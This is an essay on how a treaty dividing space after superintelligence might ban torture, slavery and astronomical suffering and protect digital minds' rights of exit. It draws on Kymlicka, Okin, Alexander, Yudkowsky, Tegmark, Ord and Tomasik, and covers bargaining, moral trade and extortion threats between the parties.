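| Source | Example | Ban on torture | Ban on slavery | Ban on astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | A ruler torments copies of his rivals for pleasure | Applies | Probably applies, since he owns them | Applies only on a vast scale |
| Punishment | A religious party builds a hell for apostates | Applies, unless the ban exempts lawful punishment | Probably does not apply | Applies only on a vast scale |
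| Indifference | A party fills planets with wildlife and lets it starve | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies on a vast scale |
| By-product of useful computation | A company simulates frightened people to predict how real ones will behave | Depends on whether the ban requires intent | Depends on whether being simulated counts as forced labour | Applies on a vast scale |

A ban on cruelty is the easiest to justify, because the ruler cannot claim to be pursuing some other good and hardly anyone would want to defend him. Cruelty may also produce the worst suffering per victim, because the person inflicting it is trying to make the suffering worse.

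Punishment is harder, because the people who inflict it usually think they are doing right. Many believers have held that God justly punishes some people with eternal torment, and a party of such believers might want to inflict that punishment itself. Whether it could do so would depend on how the ban was worded. The United Nations Convention against Torture, for example, exempts pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. If the settlement copied that exemption, a party could permit eternal torment by making it a lawful punishment.

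A ban on torture would do little to prevent suffering caused by indifference. Factory farming, for example, causes a great deal of suffering that nobody wants, since farmers crowd animals together to produce cheap meat and gain nothing from the pain itself. A slavery ban would help digital workers who could not quit, but not wild animals, which nobody forces to work. To cover these cases, the parties would need a rule about outcomes, like Forethought's.

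Suffering that is a by-product of computation is the most awkward case, because the computation may be worth a great deal to whoever runs it. Examples include the historians who simulate Cannae and an AI that tests a medical treatment on a billion simulated patients. Parties that gain nothing from torture would happily give it up, but they might fight hard for a research exemption. An outcome rule would let them simulate patients until the suffering became astronomical, and would then stop them however useful the research was.

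Combining an act rule with an outcome rule would cover more of the cases in the table than either rule alone, but it would still permit careless harm on a modest scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* recommends promoting moral norms against even risking large-scale suffering, along with stable political institutions that favour compromise. If a party's engineers took such a norm seriously, they would check whether a simulation could suffer before they ran it, whereas an enforcer that acted only on violations would intervene after the suffering had begun.

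### A thousand territories in a billion

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still find it unimportant, because a thousand cruel territories out of a billion are one millionth of the total. If the other 999,999,000 are wonderful, the future as a whole is about as good as it could have been.

Whether this is right depends on how one compares suffering with happiness. If each good territory has a value of 1, each cruel territory has a value of −*k*, and a fraction *f* of the territories are cruel, then the average value is 1 − *f*(1 + *k*). Here *f* is one millionth.

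On a symmetric view, suffering and happiness of the same intensity and duration count equally. If a cruel territory produces suffering as efficiently as the others produce happiness, *k* is 1, and the cruelty lowers the value of the future by two parts in a million. The future would become bad overall only if *k* reached about a million. A symmetric utilitarian would still prefer a future without the thousand cruel territories, but would see more value in a rule that made all the others even 0.001% better.

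Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering. Moderate ones set *k* higher, perhaps at ten or a thousand, because they hold that the worst agony is much worse than the greatest joy is good. At a thousand, the loss is about 0.1% of the value of the future, which is much larger but still a small share.

On the stronger versions, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so the sum can't represent them with any finite *k*. Someone with this view compares a future that contains a thousand cruel territories with one that contains none. The 999,999,000 happy territories are the same in both, so they don't affect the comparison. A ban that worked would remove almost everything this person most wants to prevent.

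Someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering gets little from dividing the cosmos. An environmentalist can fill a territory with forests, and a hedonist can fill one with pleasure. Someone who wants to prevent suffering can keep it out of their own territory, but most of it would happen in other people's. This person would most want the settlement to include a rule about those other territories, and might give up many galaxies to get one.

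People do not need an unusual moral theory to be troubled by the thousand territories. Most people would be horrified to learn of a torture chamber under their city, and would not feel better on hearing that it occupied a millionth of the floor space, because the happiness of everyone else in the city does nothing for the people being tortured.

Even a tiny share of a single territory's resources could also support torture on a vast scale. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Sun gives off nearly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. If computers became as efficient as brains, a ruler could use a millionth of a Sun-like star's power to torment about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> digital people at once. That is more than a hundred million times as many people as have ever lived.

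Two parties can therefore accept the same forecast of a thousand cruel territories and want very different things from the negotiations. This doesn't settle whether the parties should adopt a ban, because on a symmetric view a rule that drove enough of them out of the settlement could do more harm than it prevented.

### The dictator's share

The treaty itself could give a cruel ruler his territory. In 2026, a critic of Plan A objected that if the United States and China develop superintelligence together and then let each other do as they like with their shares, an autocrat could hold unlimited power over something like 10<sup>52</sup> future people forever. The critic found this deeply wrong even if those people's lives were worth living.

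Plan A leaves existing rulers in charge for a long time. In Astral Codex Ten's account, trustworthy AIs take control of the nuclear missiles in about 2040, while the American president and China's paramount leader keep making everyday policy. A settlement in space that followed the same pattern would make a dictator safer than any dictator on Earth has been. The enforcer would stop his neighbours from attacking him, and if medicine had cured ageing, old age would not end his rule.

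In the discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues, a defender of the plan answered a similar worry about religious fundamentalists. The defender argued that the obvious alternative to a liberal division is an all-out struggle over whose ideas rule the future, in the hope that the winner is better than liberalism. People used to fight religious wars for reasons they thought excellent, and agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals they have tried. The same reasoning applies to a dictator who already has an army and a superintelligence. Refusing him a share leaves him with both, and he might win the whole cosmos in the fight that follows.

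The parties could reduce the danger by giving shares to individuals rather than governments. One reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues described the epilogue's scheme as giving each person about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. A dictator would then start with no more than any of his subjects. But the epilogue lets people sell their claims, and a dictator could force his subjects to sell him theirs.

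*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes forbidding people to transfer their space resources at all, whether by selling them, pledging them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. The ban is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. It would also keep a dictator from becoming the legal owner of his subjects' galaxies, though it would not stop him from giving the owners orders.

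The bans on torture and slavery would stop him from using that power to torture people, own them, or force them to work. Many of his subjects would then have tolerable lives instead of unbearable ones, so the bans deal with the most frightening part of the objection.

The existing bans would not stop a ruler from raising trillions of people to worship him, keeping them healthy and comfortable, and forbidding them ever to leave. The defender in the discussion suggested that the parties might add some right to leave, which the scenario does not spell out, and perhaps a rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. The defender thought a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define than the existing bans.

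## The case for guaranteeing rights to everyone inside a territory

Supporters of inhabitants' rights think a ruler's captive worshippers have a claim against him even if they live in comfort, because they never agreed to the settlement that put them in his power.

The argument starts from the fact that the parties to a contract can give up only their own rights. Two neighbours can agree where the fence between them runs and promise not to complain about each other's gardens, but they cannot agree that one of them may lock up his lodger, because the lodger's freedom does not belong to either of them. Similarly, the parties to a settlement can divide the stars and waive their own objections to what happens in each other's territories, but they cannot waive the objections of the people who will live there.

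This shows that the inhabitants keep their claims, but not that anyone has to enforce them. The neighbours, however, have set up an enforcer that turns back rescuers. It also stops the inhabitants from building weapons that could threaten it, and those may be the only weapons that could overthrow their ruler. A defender of the boundary-only mandate could say that the neighbours wrong nobody by staying at home, but a government that posts soldiers outside a private prison bears some responsibility for the prisoners, even if the soldiers never go in.

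Creating the inhabitants does not entitle the ruler to keep them from leaving. He might argue that they owe him their existence and have lost nothing, since their lives are pleasant and he would never have created them if he had been obliged to let them go. But the same argument would wrongly imply that the many farmers who had children mainly for help with the harvest owned those children.

### Protecting a group and protecting its members

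The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two things a minority might want from the law. External protections guard the group against the society around it, for example by stopping outsiders from buying up a tribe's land. Internal restrictions let the group limit its own members' freedom, for example by punishing anyone who leaves its church. Study notes from the education publisher tutor2u summarise his view of the two as "good group rights" and "bad group rights".

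Kymlicka's reason is that groups matter because of what they do for their members. *The Problem with Liberalism* quotes him as saying that liberals can endorse minority rights only so far as these respect the freedom or autonomy of individuals. Galenkam traces Kymlicka's disagreement with Kukathas to the fact that Kymlicka puts autonomy first, while Kukathas puts tolerance first.

An AI that enforced only the boundaries would protect every party from outsiders more strongly than any group on Earth has ever been protected, and would put no limit on how a party restricted its own inhabitants. Someone who followed Kymlicka would accept this protection only if the party did not use it against those inhabitants.

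Kymlicka also thought that immigrants could claim less special protection than national minorities, since they had chosen to come. He made exceptions for refugees and for groups descended from enslaved people. Minds that a party creates in its own territory resemble these groups, because they had no choice about where to live.

The distinction does not always give a clear answer. Janet Halley, a critic of cultural rights, restates it in *Culture Constrains* and replies that the problems are much deeper. One difficulty is that the same measure can protect a culture from outsiders and restrict the people inside it. A party that jams foreign broadcasts, for example, protects its culture but also keeps its own inhabitants from learning that they could live differently.

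### When a right to leave is worth little

Kukathas holds that people who stay in a group they could leave have accepted its authority. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin disputed this in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). A person has a formal right of exit if nobody may lawfully stop her from leaving, but she has a realistic one only if she could actually use it.

The people with the most reason to leave a community often have the hardest time leaving. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that a woman ought to obey. A woman of twenty in such a community might have three children and no money, and speak only her parents' language. She is legally free to leave, but she would have to see leaving as something a decent person might do, find somewhere to go, and give up nearly everyone she knows.

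Members who obviously can't leave also have less influence within the group, because elders have much less reason to listen to them than to members who might go. An enforcer that took Okin's point seriously would therefore have to provide schooling and a means of support as well as a right to leave.

### Three designs with two layers of rules

Several writers have imagined worlds in which communities make their own laws and a higher authority guarantees certain things to everyone. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), which Scott Alexander wrote long before he worked on *AI 2040*, describes one. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group that wants to found a colony. A united government called UniGov forbids the colonies to invade one another and stops pollution that spreads between them. Each colony decides how much contact to have with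 the others, so nobody may broadcast pornography to a puritan island or bring televisions to one that has renounced technology.

Alexander considers protecting children UniGov's most important task. In his example, conservative Christians found a colony and have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket and fly the next day to an island that suits her better. If the colonists try to stop her or threaten her family, UniGov burns their city.

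He grants that this is not enough, because an abused child may not know she can leave or may feel that leaving would betray her parents. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every colony to give each child a class on the other communities and how to reach them. The capital takes in anyone with nowhere particular to go.

Alexander says that UniGov does very little, and unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, reads it as a narrow authority whose core job is to protect the right of exit. Yet protecting that right requires substantial intervention inside each colony, which may refuse every foreign book and visitor but must admit the teacher. Alexander also worries about people who attend a colony's expensive schools as children and then move away to avoid paying for the next generation's, and suggests that UniGov might charge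 them higher taxes. The owner of a digital mind could similarly complain that the mind owes him the cost of creating it, and a large enough debt would make the right of exit worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a different arrangement in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in "polises", computers a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. Yudkowsky saw two dangers in a world of independent polises. If every new superintelligence founds its own, one of them will eventually be an aggressor. Perfect defences would remove that danger, but they would also prevent outsiders from intervening in a "hell polis" whose rulers create and torture trillions of victims. Forethought described this drawback of defence dominance twenty-five years later.

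Yudkowsky's answer was the Sysop, short for system operator, a benevolent superintelligence that would act as the operating system for the solar system and later for all of human space. Communities could run their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if anyone created a sentient being and began to abuse it. If some people stayed on Earth and lived without advanced technology, the Sysop would keep out of their way, but would still prevent anyone there from making an AI to torment on a home computer. He imagined that people who disliked supervision might not notice it until they tried to turn their property into a laser aimed at someone's house and got an error message.

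The Sysop protects a mind where it is, so the mind need not know about an outside world or ask to go there. Yudkowsky expected a benevolent superintelligence to choose something like this, but he did not want programmers to build it in as a fixed goal. He thought the superintelligence should choose otherwise if, for example, people who hate supervision would suffer more under it than the victims of hell polises would suffer without it.

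One scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) combines both kinds of protection. A "benevolent dictator" AI divides the Earth into sectors, including a hedonistic sector, a wildlife sector and many sectors for different religions. Universal rules forbid people to harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds local rules, which may be strict. The AI carries out every punishment itself, because a human who punished another would break the rule against harm.

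The AI teaches all children that other sectors exist and that they may move there. Someone who breaks a local rule may choose banishment instead of the punishment. But if two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality, they can either go to jail or leave forever and lose their friends.

Tegmark does not recommend this world. Some of its residents wish they had more say over their future, but keep quiet because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others are outraged by what goes on in other sectors and fear that their children will move there. He contrasts it with a "libertarian utopia" whose only rule is respect for property. There, a vindictive psychopath could legally take an uploaded copy of his enemy and torture it more intensely, and for longer, than a biological body could endure.

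### Why exit fails for digital minds

Alexander's runaway daughter and Tegmark's two women each have only one body, so their communities lose their hold on them when they leave. Someone who owns digital minds could keep control of those minds in ways a village elder could not, such as by keeping copies of any that leave.

He could build minds that never want to leave and would sincerely refuse every offer to do so. He wouldn't need to know how to design such a mind. Suppose he creates a million different minds, the enforcer offers each of them a way out, and all but ten accept. He then copies each of the ten a hundred billion times, and now has a trillion workers, hardly any of whom want to leave. Nozick hoped that free movement would eliminate bad communities, but here it removes the people who would object to one.

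An owner who keeps backups of digital workers can replace any who leave. If a worker leaves on Monday, the owner can restart her from Sunday's backup, and on Tuesday she is back at work with no memory of having left. A transfer made in good faith has a similar problem, because moving a digital mind to another computer means writing a copy of it there. If the original keeps running, one person has escaped and another, who wanted to escape just as much, is still inside.

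The owner could also pause a mind, and a paused mind cannot ask for anything. If he monitored his workers' thoughts, he could stop each one when it first thought of leaving and restart it from an hour earlier. And if the enforcer visited annually, a mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would wait a million subjective years between visits.

Finally, the owner might never tell the minds that anything exists outside their world. Okin's young wife at least knows that there are other towns, but the legionary at Cannae has never heard of a computer. If a messenger from the enforcer appeared in his tent and offered him passage to another world, he might reasonably think he was dreaming.

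Even a digital mind that knows about the outside and wants to go there needs a computer to run on. A refugee brings her body across the border and can look for work, but a digital mind that leaves its owner's computer stops running unless someone has another computer ready for it.

### The rights that would have to replace exit

The enforcer would need a longer list of rights to block these methods. The table shows what each right would forbid an owner to do and a case in which it would be hard to apply.

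| Right of the inhabitant | What an owner could not do | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| To know about the outside and reach the enforcer | Hide the outside world from minds, block their messages, or run them too fast for help to arrive in time | An exact historical simulation |
| Not to be altered without consent | Delete a wish to leave, erase memories, or return a mind to an earlier state | A mind too distressed to agree to treatment |
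| To have a mind able to refuse | Design or select minds that cannot want to leave | A mind that really does enjoy its work |
| To control its copies | Restart a backup of someone who has left, or copy those who stay without asking | A mind that agrees to copying, and a copy that objects |
| To keep running | Pause, slow or delete a mind to silence or punish it | An owner who runs out of energy |
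| To have resources of its own | Create a mind without giving it the computing power it needs, or charge it rent for existing | A mind that wants a trillion children |
| To have somewhere to go | Delay a transfer, or keep someone because of a debt | A newcomer whom no territory will admit |

All of these rights assume that the mind holding them matters morally. People still disagree about which AIs would, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss this question in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

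The right not to be altered is probably the most important, because an owner who can edit minds can get around the other rights. It cannot be absolute, though, because a mind in agony from a programming error may be unable to agree to the repair. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want treatment, and an enforcer could allow repairs on the same basis. The enforcer would then have to check that owners were not describing a wish to leave as an error.

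Copying also complicates consent. A mind might agree to let its owner make a thousand copies of it for some dull job. Each copy would remember agreeing, but could fairly object that the original had committed someone else to the work. If copies are inhabitants in their own right, the original's agreement can permit the owner to make them, but it cannot oblige them to stay.

Yudkowsky saw that a right to resources would need a limit on reproduction. He suggested that nobody should create a new citizen without transferring a "Minimum Living Space" to it, perhaps enough computing power to run at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe. He worried that humanity might otherwise clone itself into poverty within seconds. Arithmetic supports this worry. A Sun-like star could power about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> minds at 20 watts each. If a single mind copied itself, and the population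 doubled every second, it would reach that limit in under a minute and a half. After that, every new mind would have to take its power from an existing one.

His rule might protect inhabitants better than any inspection, because an owner would have to give each mind he created a permanent share of his computing power. An owner who wanted a trillion workers would have to give away a trillion shares. He could still create the workers, but he would no longer control what they needed to survive, so he would have to offer them a reason to stay.

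Somebody must also provide a place for people who leave a territory. Its owner cannot, and other parties may not want the newcomers. One solution, suggested by Alexander's capital, is for the enforcer in each star system to keep a refuge with its own computers and power supply. The parties would have to set aside resources for these refuges when they divided the stars.

### When numbers defeat individual rights

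The table does not include a vote, because a right to vote works badly when voters are easy to make. In *Can't Unbirth a Child*, Yudkowsky imagines a lonely AI that creates trillions of sentient companions. They are friendly, capable of happiness and willing to pay for their living space, but they care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. They sue for legal rights and try to register to vote, which would let them outnumber human voters by hundreds to one. Refusing them seems unjust, and by then it is too late to decide not to create them.

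A party could use the same method on purpose. *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (Kymlicka, 1998) describes three ways a state can disempower a national minority without violating any member's civil or political rights. It can encourage other people to settle in the minority's homeland, redraw or weaken the province the minority controls, or choose an official language that disadvantages the minority. Outnumbering a minority with settlers usually takes decades. A party with enough computers could add a trillion loyal citizens to a dissenting province in an afternoon, and every dissenter would still have all the rights in the table.

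To prevent this, the parties would have to add protections for groups within a territory, such as guaranteed self-rule or a limit on mass creation. They could also let dissenters leave together and take their computing power with them. That might be enough to protect a community of digital minds, but it would do little for people attached to a particular place.

### The argument over indoctrination

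Indoctrination was the main subject of a July 2026 exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum, below the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*. A commenter called UmamiCuboid doubted that it was wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. The commenter considered the scenario's bans on slavery and torture vague and far from sufficient, and added that even if nobody suffered, the better things people might have done with those regions would be lost.

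The defender of the plan argued that live-and-let-live was better than an all-out contest over values. UmamiCuboid replied that live-and-let-live has victims too, and gave the example of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which was plainly terrible for the country's women. The defender was not very worried about dogma, expecting cultures to change so much over trillions of years that the first settlers' beliefs would hardly matter. The defender thought that even people who enforced a faith for a billion years would probably create beautiful and alien ways of living within it.

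This optimism depends on cultures remaining able to change. UmamiCuboid expected AI to lock values in instead, and credited the point to the researcher Wei Dai. Believers who asked an AI to keep them faithful would be choosing for themselves, but their children would grow up among very persuasive machines used constantly to prevent doubt.

An enforcer that banned brainwashing could recognise an owner who edited a belief directly into a mind, but an AI tutor that answered all of a child's questions in favour of the faith would be harder to classify. Under Alexander's design, UniGov does not have to decide which teaching counts as brainwashing, because it lets the parents teach what they like and makes sure the child also hears from someone else. However, one hour with a UniGov teacher may do little to counter ten years with a superhuman tutor, so the enforcer might have to provide a tutor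 of its own.

One participant suggested it might help to guarantee people a warning whenever they would certainly later wish they had been warned. The participant offered this principle as a short version of coherent extrapolated volition, the idea of guiding an AI by what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The defender called the principle a good start, but wanted any settlement to rest on rules that a fairly intelligent reader would recognise as reasonable from a single paragraph, and had no such paragraph for coherent extrapolated volition. A right to warnings is simple enough to pass that test, but it protects only people who would later regret their choice, which excludes anyone successfully indoctrinated into never regretting it.

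UmamiCuboid would have preferred to hand the future to a superintelligence already known to have good values, but conceded that this was politically less feasible. The choice may be less stark than either side suggested. Guaranteeing rights to inhabitants also follows the principle of live and let live, but applies it to individuals rather than territories. A fundamentalist party could keep its laws and preachers, and would lose only the power to stop people from leaving and to raise children who had never heard of any other way to live.

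### Does a list of rights impose liberalism on everyone?

Many parties would regard that loss as an attack on their way of life. A strict religious community may believe that children who hear about other faiths are in danger of damnation, and no enforcer could give every child Alexander's class without overruling that community. Kukathas would add that a list of rights needs an interpreter, who will share some party's morality.

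In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh criticises a similar demand on Earth. He reads Okin as asking minorities to reform their treatment of women before they receive any group rights, and calls this impractical, dangerous and counterproductive. Outsiders often misjudge minority practices. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated, yet many French feminists saw it only as a sign of subordination.

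Supporters of inhabitants' rights can reply that the enforcer can't avoid taking sides. If it guards a territory's boundary and ignores a prisoner who asks to leave, it sides with the jailer. They can also add that most of the rights in the table have no effect until an inhabitant uses them. A nun who wants to spend her life in silence and obedience can do so in a territory with a full exit right, and the enforcer never has to decide whether her life is a good one. Parekh's example supports this kind of right, because anyone who had asked the girls about their headscarves would have learned that they wanted to wear them.

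The reply is weaker for rights that take effect without a request. Children do not ask for a class on other communities, and a mind that does not yet exist cannot ask its maker to leave it able to refuse. In these cases the enforcer acts on someone else's behalf, applying the liberal judgement that people should be able to question the life they were born into. But without the enforcer, the maker would impose his own judgement, and the mind would have no way to undo it. A child who has taken the class can still choose her parents' faith. But if her parents believe that the faith includes innocence of other ways of life, they will think the class has taken away part of it that the enforcer cannot restore.

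## How much agreement each added rule costs

A party that sees a rule as an attack on its faith can refuse to sign. If that party is strong enough to seize space for itself, the settlement may fail without it, leaving nobody protected from conquest. Anyone who wants to add a rule to the enforcer's mandate has to weigh the good it would do against the risk that some parties will refuse to sign.

### Twenty signatures

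Suppose 20 parties must all sign, and each would accept a particular clause with probability 0.95. If each decision is independent, the chance that all 20 accept the clause is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, so a rule that almost every party likes would fail more often than it passed. The chance that they all accept three such clauses is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.05. If each party accepts a clause with probability 0.99, one clause passes with probability of about 0.82, and all three pass with probability of about 0.55.

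The number of parties matters as much as the popularity of the rule. If only the United States and China had to sign, a clause that each accepts with probability 0.95 would pass nine times in ten. With 195 countries, even a clause that each accepts with probability 0.99 would pass only about one time in seven. But a settlement between two governments would exclude almost everyone else, and the strongest governments may be the least willing to accept limits on what they do at home.

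This model overstates how much each added rule lowers the chance of agreement. It assumes that objections are independent, but a party that rejects a torture ban because it resents all outside interference will probably reject a slavery ban too. If the same parties object to all three clauses, the three pass together as often as one would alone, with probability 0.36. Adding a slavery ban to a torture ban would then lower the chance of agreement only a little. Adding an exit right might lower it much more, because it would offend strict religious communities that have no wish to torture or enslave anyone.

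An objection to a clause also need not end the talks, because the parties can reword or drop the clause. The chance that the whole settlement collapses may therefore be far smaller than the remaining 0.64, which is the chance that somebody objects.

Some added rules increase agreement. For example, people who mainly want to prevent suffering may have no reason to sign without a ban on torture. If powerful AIs can help or obstruct the settlement, they may prefer one that protects minds like theirs.

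Every answer in the model is also a fixed yes or no, but a party that dislikes a clause may accept it in exchange for something else it wants.

### Buying a signature

Suppose the party that simulates Cannae would give up to two galaxies to keep its simulation, and another party would give up to thirty to have it stopped. If the second party gives five galaxies to the first in exchange for its signature on a ban, the first gains the equivalent of three galaxies and the second gains the equivalent of twenty-five. Any transfer between two and thirty galaxies would leave both better off.

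*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

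Tomasik expects people who want to reduce suffering to give up territory in exchange for less suffering in trades of this kind. They could give stars and planets to parties that agree to use algorithms that don't suffer, even if these take slightly more resources to run. They can be generous because they need only some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, and don't want to fill the cosmos with anything. Tomasik has serious reservations about colonising space at all, but would accept it in the hope that the people who want it will maintain safeguards against suffering in return.

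Careful drafting can reduce how much a rule's opponents have to give up. Tomasik imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the pain in them, and animal welfarists, who want to remove most of that pain. If each side has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, then fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. A compromise could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and replace some others with robots. Tomasik suggests that both sides might value this at about 60. The historians might agree to a version of Cannae in which wounded soldiers lose consciousness at once, and ask for less compensation than they would for giving up the whole battle.

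Some parties will not give up certain practices, however much territory they are offered. According to Tomasik, people who hold something sacred often become less willing to compromise on it when offered money, though they may give it up for something else they consider sacred. A party that believes God commands it to punish apostates might find an offer of five galaxies insulting, but it might consider an offer to protect its holy places on Earth forever.

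### Who pays

The example is easy because one party values the ban enough to compensate the historians by itself. Suppose instead that the benefit of 30 galaxies is spread equally over the other 19 parties, so that the ban is worth about 1.6 galaxies to each. The historians want at least two galaxies in exchange, so no single party would give up enough to get the ban, even though the other parties together would gain fifteen times what the historians would lose.

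Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes the general problem. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it has it, including those who paid nothing, so each person would rather let others pay.

Conditional promises help less than one might expect. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on a shared good at one cent. They can sign a contract that requires every signatory to pay $1 if at least 900 people sign. If the contract takes effect, each person gets at least $9 of benefit, and each signatory pays only $1. But people who expect 900 others to sign would rather keep their dollar. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the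 time. With 100 million people who value the good far less, a successful contract would return $900 of benefit for each dollar paid but would almost never get enough signatures.

A contract that funds a public good only if everyone signs removes the temptation to leave payment to others. But a single stubborn or irrational person can block it for everybody. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought concludes that the best available solution is probably a government that can tax people.

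Because the parties to a settlement are dividing galaxies that nobody owns yet, they can also compensate the historians for the ban by giving them more galaxies. If the historians get five extra galaxies and the other 19 parties each get about a quarter of a galaxy less, nobody has to collect any money. But the agreement must still be unanimous, so any of the 20 parties could hold it up to demand a larger share.

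### What the parties fall back on

Both sides of a moral trade must prefer it to what would happen if they did not trade, which Ord calls the default option.

Who pays for the ban depends on the default rule. If each party may do as it likes until it agrees otherwise, the opponents of the Cannae simulation must compensate the historians. If such a simulation requires the others' consent, the historians must buy permission. They would offer at most two galaxies to a party that wants at least thirty, so the simulation would not run and nobody would pay. The simulated soldiers are protected under both defaults, but the historians end up several galaxies richer under the first.

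Military power shapes the default if the alternative to a settlement is war. Tomasik considers a version of the ecologists' dispute in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight. He applies the Nash solution, a standard bargaining rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The welfarists get about 34 instead of the 20 they could expect from fighting, and the ecologists get about 88 instead of 80, so the stronger side still gets far more of what it wants. The animals, like the soldiers at Cannae, have no chance of winning a fight, so their suffering counts only as much as the welfarists can make it count.

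A reader of Neyman's proposal pointed out that the possibility of war shapes international politics today, so if a night watchman prevents war, a great deal depends on what replaces war as the last resort. On Earth, the parties could perhaps fall back on present property rights. Space has no present owners, so the watchman's designers would have to choose a fallback there. Any major power that expected to do worse under that fallback than without a watchman might object to the whole scheme. The parties might therefore have to settle some of the hardest questions about ownership at the start, although part of the watchman's appeal was that it would let them postpone these questions.

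### A flat ban or a price for each case

The parties could also leave a ban on torture out of the AI's mandate and pay people to refrain from it case by case. This would let the most valuable exceptions survive. Someone who gains almost nothing from a cruel simulation would take a small payment to stop, while someone using one to test a cure for a terrible disease would refuse.

Paying people to refrain from cruelty rewards them for planning it. Ord gives the example of someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A party in space could do this on a much larger scale. If preparing a convincing hell takes one galaxy and somebody pays five to prevent it, the party gains four and has a reason to prepare another. A buyer with a hundred galaxies would have nothing left after twenty such payments.

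Ord does not think this would make moral trade do more harm than good, because people would stop making offers if they came to believe their offers were making things worse. That is a good reply for a market in vegetarianism, where a seller who finds no buyers loses nothing by going back to ordinary meals. It is less reassuring if a party has already built a hell and bound itself to switch it on unless somebody meets its demands.

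Parties who bargain for limits on conduct in other territories would also struggle to know what they were getting. Ord distinguishes factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that it would have behaved differently without the deal. Inspection and penalties can support factual trust, and Forethought's local enforcers could provide both in every star system. Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. An enforcer could confirm that Andy in Andromeda is not torturing anyone, but might not be able to tell whether he ever wanted to.

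Distance makes case-by-case payment even less practical. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which is about 110 million light years across. Representatives sent as a signal from the edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and their decisions would take just as long to travel back. A victim could not wait that long for somebody to make an offer. Tomasik thinks bargaining would be easiest before the first probes leave.

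A flat ban avoids most of these problems if the parties agree on compensation for it when they sign. A party might still pretend to love torture to get more compensation, but it could do so only once. It could not invent new cruelties later and demand more for refraining from them.

A flat ban also stops valuable exceptions. Tomasik describes a company whose most effective method of training robots makes them suffer. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company use the method only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. A settlement could similarly ban inflicting suffering but license particular research. A party that wanted to cause suffering would then have to justify it, instead of waiting for others to compensate it for refraining. The parties would still have to agree on who grants the licences, which may be harder than agreeing on the ban.

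### Threats

Paying someone to refrain from cruelty can be a moral trade or a surrender to extortion, and the payment may be the same in both cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain the difference in their essay for Forethought. Both sides of an ordinary trade can agree that it makes the world no worse. But if Alice commits herself to mistreating animals unless Bob pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved, whether he pays or not.

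Advanced AI could make such threats more effective, because the technology that lets people sign unbreakable contracts would also let Alice bind herself to carry out her threat. MacAskill's shorter piece for Forethought adds that groups might change their own values so that they really want to do what their victims fear.

Carrying out threats could do great damage with few resources. If a thousandth of all resources went into it, and each unit did a thousand times more harm than the good it could have done otherwise, the harm would cancel out the entire value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people with good values may be less likely to threaten others. These people could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

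Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every side would accept a legal system against threats, or that such a system would be stable. They have not studied threats closely, and they say little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

A ban on torture would remove the means of carrying out some of the worst threats, so it matters whether enough parties would sign it. If 20 parties were all equally good at extortion and equally vulnerable to it, each would gain by threatening the other 19 and lose by giving in to them. On average these gains and losses would cancel out, leaving only the effort of preparing the threats and the suffering when somebody carried one out, so all 20 would do better under a ban.

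Real parties would not be so evenly matched. One that cares only about its own comfort has little to fear from cruelty in other territories, but it could extort a great deal from parties that care about strangers. A ban would leave it worse off, so it might demand compensation for what it could no longer extort.

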